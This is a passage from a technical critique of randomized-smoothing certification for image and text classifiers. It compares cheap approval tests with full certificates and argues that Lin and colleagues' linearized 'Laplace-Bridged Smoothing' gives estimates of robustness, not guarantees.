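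The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the quick test approved 29% of a ResNet-50's answers, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was much lower, at 0.3% of all inputs.

The saving is in computation. In the main version, the answer still comes from a vote over 50 noised copies, so the usual loss of clean accuracy remains. Approving an answer takes one more run, which makes 51 runs per image instead of 2,000. A cheaper version also takes the answer from the single noised copy, and so gives up any accuracy the vote would have added. With the ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell as follows:

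| Radius | Full certificate (%) | Quick test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

The system can also run the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an answer. At radius 0.14, this approved 72% of answers, compared with 70% for the full certificate alone, but it still took an average of 829 runs per image. When a smoothed RoBERTa that deletes words classified news by topic, the quick test lowered certified accuracy against one inserted word from 84.7% to 66.3%.

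### A guarantee that rests on an approximation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is the method by Lin and colleagues that simulates the vote from a linear approximation of the network around the clean image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 real or simulated votes:

| Vote | Network trained on noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
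| Real | no | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Real | yes | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Simulated | no | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

For the network trained without noise, the simulation gives the correct class a majority on 85.4% of images, but the real vote confirms a majority for it on only 8.4%. These results would match if the simulation were accurate, so the linear approximation fails on most of the images. On ImageNet, the figures are 67.0% and 0.4%.

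Training on noise provides more evidence of the mismatch. It raises the real vote's accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowers the simulated vote's scores. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to noise training making their approximation less accurate. But the approximation was already far off without that training, since the real vote's accuracy was only 8.4%.

The paper's error theorem bounds the difference between two ways of simulating the class scores, assuming that the scores vary little under the noise. It doesn't bound the error from treating the network as linear.

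The certificate can't apply to the simulated vote, because the radius formula requires vote shares that change gradually from one input to the next, as the real ones do. The simulated vote depends on the network's scores and slopes at a single point. These can change abruptly, so a small attack that fools the undefended network could also change the simulated vote. Lin and colleagues measure certified accuracy and running time, but not accuracy under attack.

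The method saves a lot of computation, especially on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying one image with a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. But without a limit on the linearization error, the result is only an estimate of robustness, not a guarantee. The method's high clean accuracy also doesn't show that smoothing can avoid the usual accuracy loss, because the network never has to classify a noised image.
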